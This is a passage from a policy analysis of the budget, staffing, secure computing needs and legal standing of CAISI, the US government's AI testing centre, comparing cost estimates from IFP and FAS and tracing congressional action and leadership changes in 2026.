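The estimate allows a fair amount of staff time for elicitation, and IFP also expects evaluators to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning. If 20 of the 39 people in the monitoring workstream tested 20 models a year, each model would get one person-year of work, nearly twice the staff time METR put into its assessment of Anthropic. But fitting that work into the four weeks before a release would take about a dozen people, and two releases in the same month would need more than all 20 testers.

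Whether $5.7 million buys enough computing depends on the price of a run. In the earlier example, an evaluator ran 20 models 59 times each on a cyber range. At $2,500 a run, testing on that one range would use about half of CAISI's computing budget. At $168 a run, the typical cost for GPT-6.2 Astra to solve Zero Energy, it would use less than 4 per cent. Neither price includes training models further to bring out hidden abilities.

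IFP's summary includes no separate sum for uplift trials, so they would presumably be funded from the $7.1 million for contracts and grants. At the $25 an hour assumed earlier, a laboratory trial in biology with 250 people in each group would cost about $1.9 million in participants' pay alone. If the laboratory, staff and supplies cost another $1.9 million, two trials a year would use up the $7.1 million. CAISI could then afford one large trial a year and some outside expertise, but it could not repeat the trial for every generation of models.

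### A secure building

The estimate's largest omission is a facility where copies of models can be kept safe from theft. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a bigger centre, "CAISI+", that would include one. Its proposal, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, puts the setup cost at $155 million to $275 million and running costs at $67 million to $155 million a year.

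Some tests require full access to a model's weights, so the evaluator has to run the model on its own computers. Those computers become a target for foreign spies, especially if they also hold secret data about nuclear weapons. FAS wants a core facility that has no connection to outside networks and can withstand attacks by a hostile state. The facility needs only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Security therefore probably accounts for most of the cost, and nobody yet knows exactly how to achieve it. FAS cites the consultancy Gladstone AI's view that no existing data centre or AI laboratory is secure enough, and says the necessary research should start early.

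CAISI could operate without its own facility for a time. FAS suggests borrowing classified computers from the Department of Energy, and evaluators can do much of their work on a developer's servers. But there they need the company's permission for each kind of test, and the company may be able to see what they are looking for.

FAS also budgets much more per person. It plans for 80 to 150 technical staff, which works out at roughly $840,000 to $1 million each in running costs. IFP's budget comes to about $570,000 for each of its 148 technical and policy staff. At FAS's rates, those 148 people would cost $124 million to $153 million a year. The higher figure may reflect the secure computing and a more ambitious role, since CAISI+ would also do basic safety research and warn the president directly in an emergency.

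### Pay and the case for an outside laboratory

IFP's salary figure of $195,200 is low for the people CAISI needs. According to FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, AI companies frequently pay people with new doctorates twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. If the cap is $195,200, those salaries are about $390,000 and at least $976,000.

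IFP wants CAISI to use special pay rules for senior staff, but its flat rate does not include the extra cost. A draft bill in Congress would let CAISI pay its experts up to the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000. Paying all 148 experts that much would add about $15 million a year. CAISI would still offer less than a new graduate can earn in industry, so it would have to rely on people who value public service or who want to publish research that a company would keep secret.

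FAS proposes employing the scientists outside the civil service. The Commerce Department would sponsor a federally funded research and development center, a privately managed institute that works for the government under a long-term agreement. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built the Mars rovers, is one. Such a center can recruit more competitively than a government office. FAS thinks CAISI should oversee the new center and exchange staff with it.

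The drawback of an outside laboratory is the time it takes to set up. Recent centres of this kind took about 18 months, while the first models of the Mythos class went from restricted release to free download in seven months. The laboratory could therefore help with long-term research problems, such as how to build tests that last, but CAISI would need enough staff of its own to test models in the meantime.

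| Proposal | Annual cost | Staff | Setup cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, limited centre | $26 million | About 57 (calculated) | None given |
| IFP, equipped centre | $84 million | About 185 (calculated) | None given |
| FAS, CAISI+ | $67 million to $155 million | 80 to 150 technical staff | $155 million to $275 million |
| FAS, small laboratory | A few tens of millions | Dozens | None given |
| FAS, full laboratory | About $130 million at a comparable centre | About 700 at the same centre | None given |

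The equipped centre's budget would be close to the £60 million planned for AISI. Transformer reported in July that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, or nearly twice as much money per employee. AISI spends some of its money on research and grants instead of testing, but the comparison still suggests that IFP's allowances for computing and outside work are somewhat low.

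IFP also says that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it spent the same share of its government budget on evaluation as Britain does. That looks too high, because US federal spending is about four times total British public spending, which would imply roughly $350 million.

### Adding the missing items

The next table adds the missing costs to IFP's estimate. It spreads FAS's setup cost over five years, doubles the computing budget, and adds one more laboratory trial a year.

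| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| IFP's equipped centre | $84 million |
| 35 more posts, because tests keep needing replacement | $16 million |
| Expert pay up to the vice president's salary | $15 million |
| Twice as much computing | $6 million |
| One more large laboratory trial | $4 million |
| Secure facility | $31 million to $55 million |
| Total | $156 million to $180 million |

This is a rough price for the first five years, and a government could reduce it. About a quarter of the money in IFP's four workstreams pays for recruitment programmes, diplomacy and work with industry, and some of the rest pays for standards. Leaving out the secure facility would reduce the total to $125 million, but the centre would then rely on developers or other agencies for the most sensitive tests. That total is still about 50% more than IFP's figure, mainly because tests become obsolete quickly and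 good researchers are expensive.

### What Congress has decided

An American agency usually needs an authorisation law, which sets out its duties and how much Congress may give it, and a yearly appropriation law, which provides the money. CAISI has never had an authorisation of its own. For 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ.

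The president requested $27 million for the US centre in 2027, with $11 million for existing work and $16 million for faster testing of new models, studies of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The total is close to IFP's estimate for a limited centre. The administration drew up the request before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft by two members of the House of Representatives dated 2 June, would authorise much more, at $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. The centre could also charge fees to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and spend the proceeds without an appropriation. These fees are similar to the levy discussed earlier, except that they could not exceed the centre's costs. The draft has little chance of passing in this Congress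 because it would also override many state laws on AI, which most Democrats oppose.

The sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would make CAISI permanent in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote it, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needs. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a larger sum but did not want to endanger the bill. Transformer explains that a House rule stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, in this case $20 million. At IFP's prices, $20 million a year would pay for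 44 posts.

The White House has not opposed more money for CAISI. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for it. But by early December Congress had not settled CAISI's budget for 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its spending bills only on 12 November. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels as unsettled and notes that a temporary law keeps agencies running until 11 December.

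The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion in total, and an equipped CAISI would cost about 0.1 per cent of that.

IFP suggests several ways to support CAISI without a new appropriation from Congress. NIST could move money from its main research account, which had about $1.1 billion, roughly 70 per cent of it flexible. The Commerce Department could use a fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could pay CAISI for tests or lend it staff. Another bill, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation to collect private donations for NIST. But the research account may not have much to spare. A summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats puts it at $725 million in the House's 2027 bill, a cut of $119 million. One-off money is also poorly suited to hiring specialists,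 who want to know their jobs will last.

### Whether money is the main problem

CAISI's leadership turnover in 2026 gives good reason to doubt that a larger budget would have changed much. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

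The administration also reduced what outsiders could learn. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. June's ban on publishing CAISI's assessments may not have covered all of them, because NIST lists one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. If CAISI can publish reports on Chinese models but not on American ones, the public will learn less about the models Americans use most.

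Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI publish again. In his letter, he points out that the president's June order gave the classified cyber tests to other agencies and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Any new budget for CAISI therefore has to specify which cyber tests are still its job, or the government may pay for the same work twice.

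Control of the centre then moved towards the White House. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

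Working nearer to the president's advisers may make it easier for evaluators to get their attention than it was in June. Some people also expect the move to bring in more money. But critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. AISI also has close links to the top of government, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. But unlike the US centre, AISI can publish its findings, so outsiders can compare them with what ministers do.

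### Why funding and legal standing need each other

CAISI needs both the money to produce reliable findings and the authority to get officials to act on them. Suppose a larger budget raises its chance of detecting a dangerous ability in time from 40 to 80 per cent, and stronger legal standing raises the chance that officials act on the result from 10 to 60 per cent. The chance that CAISI detects the ability in time and officials act would rise from 4 per cent to 8 per cent with the budget alone, 24 per cent with the legal standing alone, and 48 per cent with both.

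| | Current budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Current standing | 4% | 8% |
| Stronger standing | 24% | 48% |

The numbers are invented, but in this example the sceptics are right that better standing achieves more than a larger budget if the government can have only one of them. Money still matters, because the larger budget raises the chance of protection by 4 percentage points without better standing and by 24 with it.

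The centre's budget and legal status also affect each other. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the $20 million bill would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Transformer adds that a permanent legal basis could help the centre attract talent. Few specialists will give up an industry salary for a job that may disappear in the next reorganisation, so without legal security some of a larger budget might go unspent.

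The law's terms matter as much as having a law. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would require the White House to include CAISI's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. These provisions would give evaluators the hearing they seem to have lacked in June.

However, the draft would not have prevented the other problems of 2026. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so the government could still remove a new head after four days. The draft does not require the centre to publish its tests of individual models, and it bars the centre from releasing information a developer has supplied unless the developer agrees. The section would expire three years after becoming law. A secure facility might be only half finished by then,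 and a researcher hired in the second year would have a guaranteed job for little more than a year.

Congress could also move CAISI. The bill that passed the science committee asks for a study of moving it out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into a separate agency within the department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Departments of Energy, War or State. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding that a profitable model is dangerous. The Department of Energy is the strongest practical choice because it already has classified computers and expertise in nuclear weapons, so CAISI might need less of FAS's $155 million to $275 million setup budget. But a move would interrupt testing while staff changed offices, security arrangements and managers. It also wouldn't close the main gap unless the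 law gave the centre a director with job security and the right to publish.
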